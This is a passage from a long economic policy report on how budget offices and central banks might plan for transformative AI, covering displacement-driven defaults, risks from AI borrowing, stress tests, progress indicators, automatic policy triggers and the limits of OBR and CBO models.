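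Several usual relationships also reverse. In an ordinary recession, share prices and interest rates fall, and most people who lose their jobs eventually find similar ones. A bank can let a borrower miss a few mortgage payments and expect to get the money later, but waiting doesn't help if the borrower's occupation has disappeared. Past recessions also hit low-paid workers hard, whereas AI may displace the well-paid professionals who took out the largest mortgages. Default rates from earlier recessions could therefore be much too low for the displacement scenario, even at the same level of unemployment.

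Barhoumi and colleagues describe the same chain in their runaway scenario, from job losses to weaker household finances, defaults, and losses at banks that lend heavily to consumers. They add that existing workers and borrowers bear the losses, while new firms get much of the gain. This particularly hurts banks, because existing firms already owe them money and a start-up with few employees may never need a loan.

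A successful technology can also ruin companies that investors once valued highly. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said last December that even if AI succeeded, not every highly valued company would be a winner, according to The Financial Express' *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. In early 2026, fear of AI competition contributed to a sell-off in software shares and raised doubts about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), because many of those funds had lent to software companies. A displacement test should include such losses even if the overall share index rises.

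The two shocks could also come one after the other. In the IMF workshop's slower scenario, investors lose faith in AI in 2027, but the technology keeps improving. The crash would then have reduced banks' capital before displaced workers began defaulting on their loans, so it makes sense to test the sequence once there is a separate test for each shock.

### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

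The crash scenario has the most current evidence. Last December, the Bank of England noted that large technology companies had paid for most AI infrastructure with their own cash and share sales, but were borrowing more. In its November 2026 report, it estimates that the largest cloud companies, the hyperscalers, will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's total. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is around 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the sector is borrowing more than the British government.

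In his February speech, Barr cited an estimate that AI would need $1 trillion of new debt over five years. At this year's pace, the hyperscalers alone would issue that much in just over three years.

Bonds are relatively easy to stress-test because their size and owners are fairly easy to find out. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The commitments include leases, promises to buy computing power, and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres. The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A bank that thinks it has lent to several independent data-centre companies may depend for repayment on one hyperscaler's promise to rent from all of them. It may therefore be unclear who the borrower is, and the loss formula requires an amount lent and a default rate for each borrower.

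Collateral is another weak point. Barr mentioned that companies used to write off computer chips over three years, but some now spread the cost of AI chips over five or more. After two years, chips that cost $100 million would be valued at $60 million on a five-year schedule, but $33 million on a three-year one. If the shorter schedule were accurate, a lender who relied on the longer one would recover far less than expected after a default. Barhoumi and colleagues also worry about rapid obsolescence, and recommend stress tests for falling valuations and for lending concentrated in a few firms.

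A crash could also spread to government bonds. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing, with limited effects on other markets so far. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November before partly recovering. The Bank warns that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell government debt. Most people expect government bonds to gain in a crash as investors seek safety, and a bank may be counting on that gain to offset other losses. A crash test should therefore have one version in which bond yields fall and another in which they rise.

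History gives some reason to take the crash seriously. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s (reported in Crosman, 2026, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*). Railways and the internet transformed the economy, but many of their early investors lost their money.

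### Has anyone run an AI stress test?

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the Treasury and the Bank of England, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The committee noted that neither the Bank nor the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In its recommendations, the committee said both "must conduct AI-specific stress testing".

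The MPs' request is narrower than the phrase "AI stress tests" suggests. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that they wanted firms to be ready for market shocks triggered by automated systems, which is a risk from AI inside finance. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports a related example from Barr, who warned in November that AI agents could speed up deposit runs. A test of that kind would measure how quickly a bank could find cash, and it could leave out unemployment.

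By March, the Bank of England had begun to consider the broader economic question. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to war-game a full-blown AI shock. An unnamed source said the Bank would consider including the results in its bank stress tests to capture a possible surge in defaults by households and companies.

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, gave the official reply to the MPs on 1 April. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) agrees that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI, and confirms that the Bank is working on scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption. She said this work would help the Bank's wider stress tests cover a broad range of AI outcomes. She also described simulations, with foreign counterparts, of whether AI trading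 agents would all buy or sell at the same time. But she did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test.

In October, the Bank of England was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It was already testing private markets, and because private lenders finance both data centres and software companies, that test should show some of the effects of an AI crash. In November, the Bank announced that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers whether firms could keep operating through cyberattacks, so it won't show whether they could absorb losses on loans.

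Britain has therefore had a formal request for one kind of AI stress test and a plan for another, and the Bank's internal scenarios could support a third. The Bank has not announced a test of bank capital based on AI displacement.

Ordinary stress tests cover part of the gap. UK lenders passed the Bank of England's general 2025 test, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. American banks passed the Federal Reserve's test in June, though Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered whether it was stressful enough. A typical test assumes a deep recession and falling asset prices, so it resembles an AI crash much more than a boom with mass unemployment. To test for a crash, supervisors mainly need better data on who has lent to whom. They would have to write a new scenario and new assumptions about default for a boom with mass unemployment,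 which is a good reason to start with that one.

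## Using the results: indicators, updates and contingency plans

Once a finance ministry or central bank has its scenarios, it needs a way to tell which one is coming true, and measures it can use if a bad one does. This is difficult because data on AI systems change early but are a poor guide to wages or tax receipts, which change late. Officials will probably have to set up some measures before they know whether they need them.

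### Korinek's four kinds of indicator

In his 2023 article, Korinek advised policymakers to track technical benchmarks, investment in AI, adoption across the economy, and macroeconomic data such as productivity and employment. In his June talk at the Bank of England, he suggested the order in which signs of a take-off would appear. Money, chips and talent would flow into AI first, while its capabilities improved quickly. Faster progress in other sciences and a fall in the value of office work would come later, and rapid economic growth would come last.

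Technical benchmarks are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and developers usually run them before releasing a system to customers. *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"* (Zhao, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, quotes Peter McCrory as saying in September that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months. But a benchmark stops being useful once AI gets nearly everything right, and its tasks tend to have clear answers, unlike much office work. The evaluator METR has found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even a perfect benchmark would give a budget office only one input to the Anthropic Institute's model, the share of tasks that AI could affect.

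Investment in AI is an early indicator because companies have to build data centres before anyone can use them. The computing power that AI used in the United States was worth about $219 billion in 2025, up from $90 billion the year before (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026, *Measuring the AI Economy*). However, investment reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong, so the same figures would fit the early stage of an economic transformation or of a crash.

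Adoption matters more for budgets, because AI changes wages and profits only when firms use it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, measures it by the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, because Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Suppose one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10 per cent and grows tenfold. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold, 5.1-fold and 6.6-fold in successive years, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

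Low prices do not show that firms have adopted AI. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the price of using some leading models has dropped by more than 99 per cent, but that uncertain regulation, compliance costs, mistrust and organisational inertia still hold firms back.

Macroeconomic data measure what finance ministries and central banks care about most, and so far they have shown little disruption. When McCrory spoke in September, American unemployment was about 4.1 per cent and TFP had not clearly surged. His explanation, as Zhao reports it, is a "J-curve" in which firms pay to reorganise their data and staff before they see any benefit, so productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises. That may well be right, but it is hard to test, because productivity would also disappoint in the first few years if AI were less useful than its developers hoped.

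### Measuring the AI economy

AI is hard to identify in national accounts because they spread it across cloud computing, software publishing and professional services, and when a firm buys AI to make something else, the purchase cancels out in the calculation of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey suggest imagining every American data centre and AI laboratory on an island that imports electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services in return. The island's GDP would measure what AI contributes.

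To estimate it, they start with how much electricity AI data centres use, work out how many hours each type of chip must have run, and multiply by the price of renting that chip. This is the source of the $219 billion for 2025. Data on how companies divide computing between training new models and serving customers are scarce, so they assume an even split. They count training as investment and add a 50 per cent markup to the other half to reflect what AI companies charge. In billions of dollars, "AI GDP" in 2025 was therefore

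$$\underbrace{110}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{164}_{\text{services}} - \underbrace{23}_{\text{electricity and labour}} = 251$$

That is less than 1 per cent of American GDP and about the same as the revenue of US passenger airlines. It grew by 145 per cent in a year.

Adjusting for quality gives a much higher growth figure of about 2,660 per cent a year, or 28-fold. The price of a given amount of AI text at constant quality falls by about 97 per cent a year. Korinek and McKelvey lower this estimate to 94 per cent because models also write longer answers each year. For training, they assume that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year.

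Most of the 28-fold growth comes from these price adjustments, because spending grew only 2.4-fold. If the true price of equivalent AI had halved, growth would have been about fivefold. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. They estimate that counting the quality gains in full would have added at most 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025, but they don't claim that official GDP is missing anything on that scale. A planner should probably put more weight on their estimates of spending and computing capacity than on the 2,660 per cent growth figure.

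The measure is still useful for fiscal policy. A treasury that is considering a tax on computing power needs to know how big the tax base is and how fast it is growing, and official statistics can't provide either. The measure also counts free chatbots, which use electricity and chips even though their users pay nothing.

The most interesting indicator for a central bank is the price of AI. Computer chips became enormously more powerful for decades without coming to dominate the economy, because their prices fell nearly as fast as their performance improved. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different, because once it can replace workers, firms will compare its price with a salary instead of with the price of last year's model. AI prices might then stop falling, and growth that GDP had not captured could show up in it quite suddenly. A central bank could watch for prices that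 level off while use keeps rising. A chip shortage or weaker competition could also keep prices up, so the bank would need data on computing capacity and profit margins to identify the cause.

The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) asks statistics agencies to start work now on satellite accounts, which are separate tables published alongside GDP. An earlier change to national accounts, treating research spending as investment, took decades to go from proposal to adoption.

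### Signals inside AI companies

The earliest sign of faster AI progress may be visible only to AI companies. Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, and both released and unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

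METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, based on a benchmark index that has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or other companies may tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

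Outsiders cannot settle this because most of the key evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers both found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

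Public statements can also lag behind what a company knows. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential version of that report put the central estimate just under twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. A finance ministry that relied on the August statement would not have learned until November how close the estimate was to a doubling.

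Companies' internal figures can mislead too. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

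The same evidence has prompted very different reactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, on a naive extrapolation, AI will fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. Lorica also considers the acceleration significant, but warns that the findings may not apply to messier real-world work. A finance ministry can take both views into account. Faster research is a reason to revise its assumptions about what AI will be able to do, but much less of a reason to revise those about how quickly hospitals or law firms will use it.

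Governments could rely less on press releases by asking AI companies, in confidence, for a few standard figures, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided. Central banks and tax authorities already handle confidential company data. The METR assessment depended on Anthropic agreeing to give outsiders access, and other companies may be less willing.

### Why calm labour data prove little so far

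Korinek and colleagues write that the mild labour-market effects to date could mean the economy is in their modest scenario or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. The data fit both interpretations because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

Some simple numbers show how little a calm year should change anyone's mind. Assume that unemployment in the extreme scenario stays at 3.9 per cent until January 2028, then rises steadily to 11.9 per cent in January 2030. The end point comes from the model, but the straight line is an illustration. New data change the odds between two scenarios as follows:

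$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of these data if extreme}}{\text{chance of these data if modest}}$$

Suppose officials give the extreme scenario a 14 per cent chance and the modest one 86 per cent. Unemployment of about 4 per cent in 2026 is equally likely in both, so observing it leaves the probability of the extreme scenario at 14 per cent. By January 2029, unemployment would have reached 7.9 per cent in the extreme scenario. A rate still at about 4 per cent then would have perhaps a 5 per cent chance in the extreme scenario and a 95 per cent chance in the modest one, so observing it would lower the probability of the extreme scenario to below 1 per cent.

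Splitting the unemployment rate by occupation would give an earlier signal than the overall rate. In the model, unemployment is normally 2.9 per cent among cognitive workers and 3.8 per cent overall, which implies about 5.3 per cent among other workers. In the extreme scenario, the cognitive rate rises to 17.9 per cent while the implied rate for other workers falls to about 2 per cent. In the substantial scenario, overall unemployment rises by less than a percentage point, but the gap between the two groups almost closes. An ordinary recession usually raises both rates, with a larger rise for manual workers.

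### Which policies are worth having anyway

If the data are not conclusive in time, governments can wait, or they can adopt policies that would help in several scenarios. Waiting lets a government see what has gone wrong and target its response. But collecting data and agreeing on a policy take time. Dynan and colleagues cite the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that cost many American factory workers their jobs. Much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched. They add that if the gains from AI went mainly to wealthy owners of capital, those owners might gain enough political influence to block some responses.

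Their closing list has seven kinds of response. The last two columns below give rough judgements about whether each could start small and what would happen if the disruption never came.

| Response | When governments would need it | Can it start small? | If the disruption never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taxes and spending in their usual relation to GDP | Productivity grows faster | It can wait for the growth | No cost |
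| More progressive taxes and benefits | The gains go to the richest fifth | Yes | Less inequality, at some cost to the budget or to incentives |
| Unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training | Workers lose jobs and have to find new ones | Yes | Still helps people who lose jobs for other reasons |
| Job subsidies, public jobs, earlier retirement, shorter weeks | Jobs remain scarce | Public jobs can; retirement rules are hard to reverse | Fewer workers in private firms, higher pension costs |
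| Universal basic income | Jobs remain scarce | Only with very small payments | A large bill for little benefit |
| Higher taxes on capital | The gains go to owners of capital | Yes | Less investment |
| Public ownership of shares | The gains go to owners of capital | Yes | Some market risk for the government |

Help for displaced workers looks best on both counts. Dynan and colleagues suggest a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, that would also cover jobs lost for other reasons. In a summary for a general audience, they propose wage insurance and better training on a limited scale, along with modest public purchases of shares. They expect such insurance to cost fairly little if the worst never happens, but they did not estimate the cost.

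### What "start small" can achieve

A small programme is useful if a government can expand it quickly. Wage insurance is fairly easy to expand. Once an agency can verify a worker's old and new pay and send the difference, covering ten times as many people mostly takes money. Training is harder to expand because it needs teachers. Courses can also prepare people for jobs that AI takes over next.

How many people a public jobs programme can employ depends on the type of work. In the 1930s, two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could do the same today, because construction now needs more skilled labour and equipment. They think care for children and older people would be more suitable, since some of it requires little training and many families want care they can't afford.

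By contrast, a government that wants shares as a hedge has to buy a substantial amount early, because the price changes while it waits. If it buys a small stake now and more once profits have clearly risen, it will pay a price for the later shares that already reflects those profits. A small fund provides legal authority and experience, but very little protection. If a fund worth 1 per cent of GDP doubled in value, the government would gain 1 per cent of GDP once, whereas a large shift from wages to profits could reduce revenue by more than that every year.

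The fund would also have to decide what to buy. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and much AI wealth is in such firms. A fund limited to listed companies would miss that wealth. They also warn that budget projections that counted expected returns without allowing for risk would make the public finances look healthier than they were.

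### Illustration: an automatic trigger

Instead of running a small programme, a legislature can pass a law that starts a larger one when an indicator crosses a threshold. Dynan and colleagues give two examples: adjustment assistance that begins when unemployment stays above a set level, and equity purchases that begin when capital's share of income stays above one. This avoids months of negotiation during a crisis, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

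The table tests three possible rules for starting extra income support. It uses the straight-line path to 11.9 per cent unemployment described above, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Support starts when | Date in the extreme scenario | Unemployment by then | Past recessions (after 2008, and 2020) | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is above 6% for six months | January 2029 | 7.9% | False alarm both times | Does not start |
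| Unemployment is above 4.5% for three months | May 2028 | 5.2% | False alarm both times | Starts around 2030 |
| The cognitive rate is above other workers' rate for three months | July 2028 | 5.9% | No false alarm | Does not start |

The 6 per cent rule makes both kinds of error, giving false alarms and responding late. It would have started support after the financial crisis, when annual unemployment peaked at just under 10 per cent, and in the Covid-19 recession, when it peaked at about 8 per cent, although AI caused neither. It also starts support eight months after the 4.5 per cent rule, and during those months an average of about 4.4 million more people than normal would be out of work and not receiving the extra help.

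Lowering the threshold to 4.5 per cent would fix the delay but cause frequent false alarms, because American unemployment has been above that level in most of the past fifty years. The extra support would become an ordinary part of the welfare state, which some voters might want, but it would no longer be insurance against AI.

Comparing occupations gives the best result here because it matches what is unusual about the scenario. It could still fail if office workers who lost their jobs stopped eating out, since waiters would then lose theirs too and the two rates could rise together. Capable robots would have the same effect. A trigger that suits one scenario can miss another with the same number of people out of work, so a budget office should test any trigger against all its scenarios.

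The harm from a false alarm depends on the policy. With unemployment at 8 per cent, a false alarm would cost roughly $300 billion a year if support were set at $42,400 a person, the more generous level that the Budget Lab at Yale considered. But much of that money would go to people who needed it in a recession anyway, and the government could stop paying when unemployment fell. A false alarm that led the government to lower the retirement age permanently would do lasting damage. Sensitive triggers therefore make sense for temporary income support, while changes that are hard to reverse should require stronger evidence or a fresh vote.

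The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, these people outnumber the newly unemployed. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would capture both groups, although it would need an adjustment for ageing, since the share also falls as more people retire.

The other example is buying shares when capital's share of income reaches a threshold. By then the government would pay more for them, because investors would have seen the higher profits coming and bid up prices. Investors might even buy ahead of the threshold because they knew the government was about to. For shares, a fixed schedule of purchases that begins now would probably work better than a trigger.

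## What official bodies have adopted, and what holds them back

CBO and the OBR both include AI in their central projections, as a small addition to productivity growth. Neither has published a quantified scenario in which AI matches people at most tasks. Some IMF economists and central bankers have described such a future, but only in words. Officials have several reasons for not going further, but most apply to putting AGI in a baseline rather than to publishing a scenario alongside it.

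### What they have published

| Body | What it has put figures on | Most severe AI future so far |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth | No separate AI scenario |
| OBR | 0.2 points a year of extra productivity growth; a falling wage share | Wages and salaries halve as a share of GDP over 45 years |
| IMF | Faster AI adoption, and a fall in AI share prices | "Runaway diffusion", in words, in a staff Note |
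| Federal Reserve | – | A "jobless boom", in words, in one governor's speech |
| Bank of England | AI-related borrowing | Internal scenarios in preparation |

CBO's 0.1-point estimate applies to the coming decade. It would make output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026). Dynan and colleagues point out that CBO has given no public figure for later years. CBO lists AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

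The range that CBO publishes around its forecast covers more AI outcomes than one would expect from the 0.1 figure. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, including inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If GDP followed the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues until 2030 and then grew at its usual rate, growth would average about 4.6 per cent, which is within the range. In the extreme scenario, it would average about 6.2 per cent, which is above it. But a range for GDP can't show income moving from wages to profits, which distinguishes these scenarios from an ordinary boom.

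CBO's sensitivity cases are milder. The largest of the four it tested in April would raise ten-year deficits by 1.6 per cent (CBO 2026).

CBO may soon revise the 0.1 figure. In October its director, Phillip Swagel, said that the forecasts due early next year would incorporate the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth, but that the extra growth would not be enough to fix the deficit (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

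The OBR has gone further, considering alternatives from less than 0.1 to 0.8 points a year around its central estimate of 0.2 over the next decade. It estimates that AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the British labour force in that time and assist another 30 per cent. A box in its July report also contains the most severe AI case that either office has quantified. In it, wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 per cent in 2075-76, while GDP and the tax rates on wages and profits stay at their baseline levels. Tax revenue ends up nearly 4 per cent of GDP lower. The OBR calls this case "highly stylised" and places it at the upper end of the published research, though short of what Korinek and Lockwood consider.

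In the OBR's scenario, the wage share halves over 45 years, falling by less than half a percentage point a year. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls by about 4 points a year. The OBR's scenario therefore tests whether the tax system can cope with a slow change. It leaves out unemployment, retraining costs and higher interest rates, which the OBR lists as further risks.

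The box also estimates only the lost tax revenue, not the resulting debt. If the loss grew steadily from nothing to 3.8 per cent of GDP, it would add about 85 per cent of GDP to government debt by 2075-76, before interest. The OBR's higher-productivity scenario, which it justifies partly by AI, lowers debt by 120 percentage points, from 300 to about 180 per cent of GDP. So if AI both raised productivity and halved the wage share, debt would be roughly 265 per cent of GDP, and most of the reduction from higher productivity would be lost. The OBR publishes the productivity scenario and the revenue estimate separately, and a reader who sees only one will misjudge AI's overall effect on the public finances.

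The IMF treats AI as both an upside and a downside risk. In its *World Economic Outlook* update of January 2026, it estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year. Faster adoption could add up to 0.3 points that year and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. These sensitivity analyses are useful, but even the highest estimate of global gains from faster adoption only matches the OBR's optimistic figure for the UK.

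### What Parliament and Congress heard in July

Two weeks after publishing its report, the OBR gave evidence to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). David Miles, a member of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, compared the views of two recent Nobel laureates. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a negligible effect on productivity, and Philippe Aghion expects it to transform the economy. Miles said the OBR's central scenario allowed for an effect that was "meaningful but definitely not transformational", and that even its optimistic case might prove too pessimistic.

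He also accepted that there might be quite a high chance that AI would make painful tax rises and spending cuts unnecessary, but he didn't think a government should "roll the dice" on behalf of people who are young now or not yet born. That is a good argument against spending the proceeds of a boom in advance. Earlier in the session, Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, had raised the other AI risk, a fall in revenue from wages, which she said was probably as important for tax revenue as population ageing. The same caution would call for more preparation for that risk than the OBR has proposed so far.

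Baroness Penn, a committee member, suggested to Miles that AI might move so fast that the changes would be far along soon after the first signals. Miles thought the first sign might be companies that expected strong demand but still cut back enormously on hiring. He saw no obvious sign of that yet.

When the chair asked what the OBR might study next year, Tom Josephs, another member of the Budget Responsibility Committee, named education spending and adaptation to climate change. He did not name AI, but said the OBR was open to ideas.

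That month, Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of Dynan's co-authors, told The Center Square, a news service, that Congress was "definitely behind" on the fiscal side. Members were debating AI safety and national security, he said, but he had seen no sign of them addressing how AI would affect federal taxes and spending. He would include a bigger boost from AI in his own forecast than CBO does, but he did not think anybody could know the right number.

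When Elmendorf and his co-authors began their paper, they were surprised by how little work existed on fiscal responses to AI. The OBR's members could at least cite a published calculation.

### Legal remit and unchanged policy

Budget offices have to take existing policy as given, and Gardiner told the Lords that the OBR "cannot model alternative policies". The OBR therefore couldn't publish a scenario in which the government responded to AGI with a basic income or a tax on computing power.

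But these rules restrict assumptions about policy, so they don't rule out scenarios in which AGI changes the economy. A scenario that keeps current policy unchanged is the sensible one to run first in any case. In January 2022, Parliament also gave the OBR more discretion over the subjects of its annual report on fiscal risks, which had previously alternated between long-term projections and specific risks.

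The harder problem is that "unchanged policy" produces odd results when wages fall. In the OBR's baseline, most working-age benefits rise in line with average earnings. The state pension follows the "triple lock", rising by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. If average earnings fell by 30 per cent over five years while prices stayed the same, these working-age benefits would fall by 30 per cent, just as many more people came to depend on them, and the state pension would rise by 13 per cent. A government would be very unlikely to let both happen.

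The OBR already publishes its tax projections under two definitions of unchanged policy, and it could do the same with benefits in an AGI scenario.

### Independence

In July 2025, an MP asked whether the Chancellor would request an AI scenario from the OBR to accompany its work on climate change and demographics. Emma Reynolds, then a Treasury minister, replied that judgements about AI were for the OBR, which had discretion over the contents of its publications (HM Treasury, *Economic Situation*, 2025). Asked a similar question that September, Lucy Rigby said that the OBR determined the content of its risks report independently.

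The ministers were right that the rules don't let them order an AI scenario from the OBR. There are good reasons for this, since a Chancellor with that power could ask for a flattering scenario. But the rules also mean that no minister has to answer for the absence of an AGI scenario, and the OBR has many other risks to study.

However, the OBR's independence doesn't prevent it from acting on its own or the Treasury from doing its own analysis. The OBR published its box on AI within a year of those answers. The Treasury has economists who can build models, and it developed one jointly with the OBR.

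The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned CBO's first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, which came out that December. The report describes how AI could affect growth, jobs, incomes and the budget, but treats the direction, size and timing of the budget effects as uncertain. A committee that wanted figures could specify the assumptions itself, for example a labour share of 45 per cent by 2030, and ask CBO to calculate the consequences. CBO could do this without having to say whether it believed the assumptions.

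### No agreed probabilities

Dynan and colleagues, two of whom have run or worked closely with budget institutions, did not try to assign probabilities to their four scenarios because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". That difficulty is a serious obstacle to putting AGI in a baseline. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which it can't find without some idea of how likely each outcome is.

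Not knowing the probability of AGI is a much weaker obstacle to publishing a scenario. The OBR gives no odds for its long-term productivity scenarios. It takes growth rates from past periods in Britain and works out what would follow if they returned. It also has a scenario in which a major shock hits the economy about once every ten years, as has happened over the past three decades. Josephs told the Lords that this was a more plausible central scenario than the OBR's baseline. An office that can publish a baseline it considers less plausible than an alternative should be able to publish an AGI scenario without claiming to know its probability.

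### A model in which wages can't collapse

The OBR's long-term model is a bigger problem. Potential output depends on private capital, public capital and labour:

$$Y = A \times K_M^{0.23} \times K_G^{0.10} \times L^{0.67}$$

Here $Y$ is potential output, $A$ is total factor productivity, $K_M$ is business-owned capital, $K_G$ is government-owned capital, and $L$ is labour. This is a Cobb-Douglas function. Like the OBR, CBO (2025) forecasts with a growth model in the tradition of the economist Robert Solow.

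In this equation, if firms pay workers what their work adds to output, wages always make up 67 per cent of output, however much capital there is. If businesses doubled their stock of machines, output and the average wage would both rise by about 18 per cent. A rise in productivity, $A$, also raises output and wages equally. More machines and better technology therefore always help workers, and by the same proportion as they help owners of capital.

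In Korinek's equation for AGI, by contrast, machines do the same work as people, so adding more of them can push wages down. No value of $A$ in the OBR's equation can reproduce that effect. The OBR had to impose its falling wage share from outside the model, which is probably why GDP doesn't change in that case.

This difficulty can be overcome. Korinek and Suh have published an equation in which wages can collapse, and a small team could solve it for the UK in weeks. The OBR also adds models when it needs them. Its July report estimated for the first time how rising debt might push up interest rates, using a model built with the Treasury that follows people of different ages through their lives. The OBR could likewise use a separate model for AI and leave its main model unchanged.

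A separate model would produce results that didn't match the baseline exactly, and officials would have to explain why. Its parameters would also be partly guesswork. But the OBR's existing parameters are well founded only for an economy that resembles the past.

### Frightening the markets

Officials may also worry that an official scenario with mass unemployment would itself do damage, because investors might sell government bonds or households might stop spending. The danger is greatest when debt is high. Swagel compared the effect of an interest-rate shock to a turbocharger, since higher rates increase the deficit, which adds to the debt and raises rates again. When he spoke, long-term US government bond yields had reached their highest level in 24 years.

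There is little evidence that scenarios have this effect, and the OBR has tested the idea more than most institutions. Its July report shows debt reaching 300 per cent of GDP in the baseline. In one alternative, the interest rate on government debt climbs to 9.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent in the baseline, and debt then rises extremely steeply. In 2021 it published a scenario in which investors lose confidence in British government debt altogether. Each time, it has explained that these illustrate pressure on the public finances, and that future governments would almost certainly act before they came true.

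An AGI scenario published without warning might well make people ask what officials know that they don't. It would cause less alarm in a report that comes out every July, between chapters on pensions and health. A central bank has more reason to be careful, because investors search everything it publishes for hints about its next decision. It could start by publishing its assumptions and the total losses for the banking system, without results for individual banks.

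### Growing out of debt

The opposite fear is that politicians will like the scenario too much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a recent G20 meeting that the only way out of the world's debt was to grow out of it. Ma reports that Bessent said in September, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." A month later, Swagel roughly estimated that growth would have to reach 5 to 6 per cent after inflation. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the required rate at 3.5 to 4 per cent.

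The debt equation suggests why these numbers differ so much. With debt at 100.6 per cent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2.3 per cent, the debt ratio stays constant when

$$1 + g = \frac{1 + r}{1 - 2.3/100.6}$$

| Interest rate on the debt | Growth needed, including inflation | Growth needed after 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
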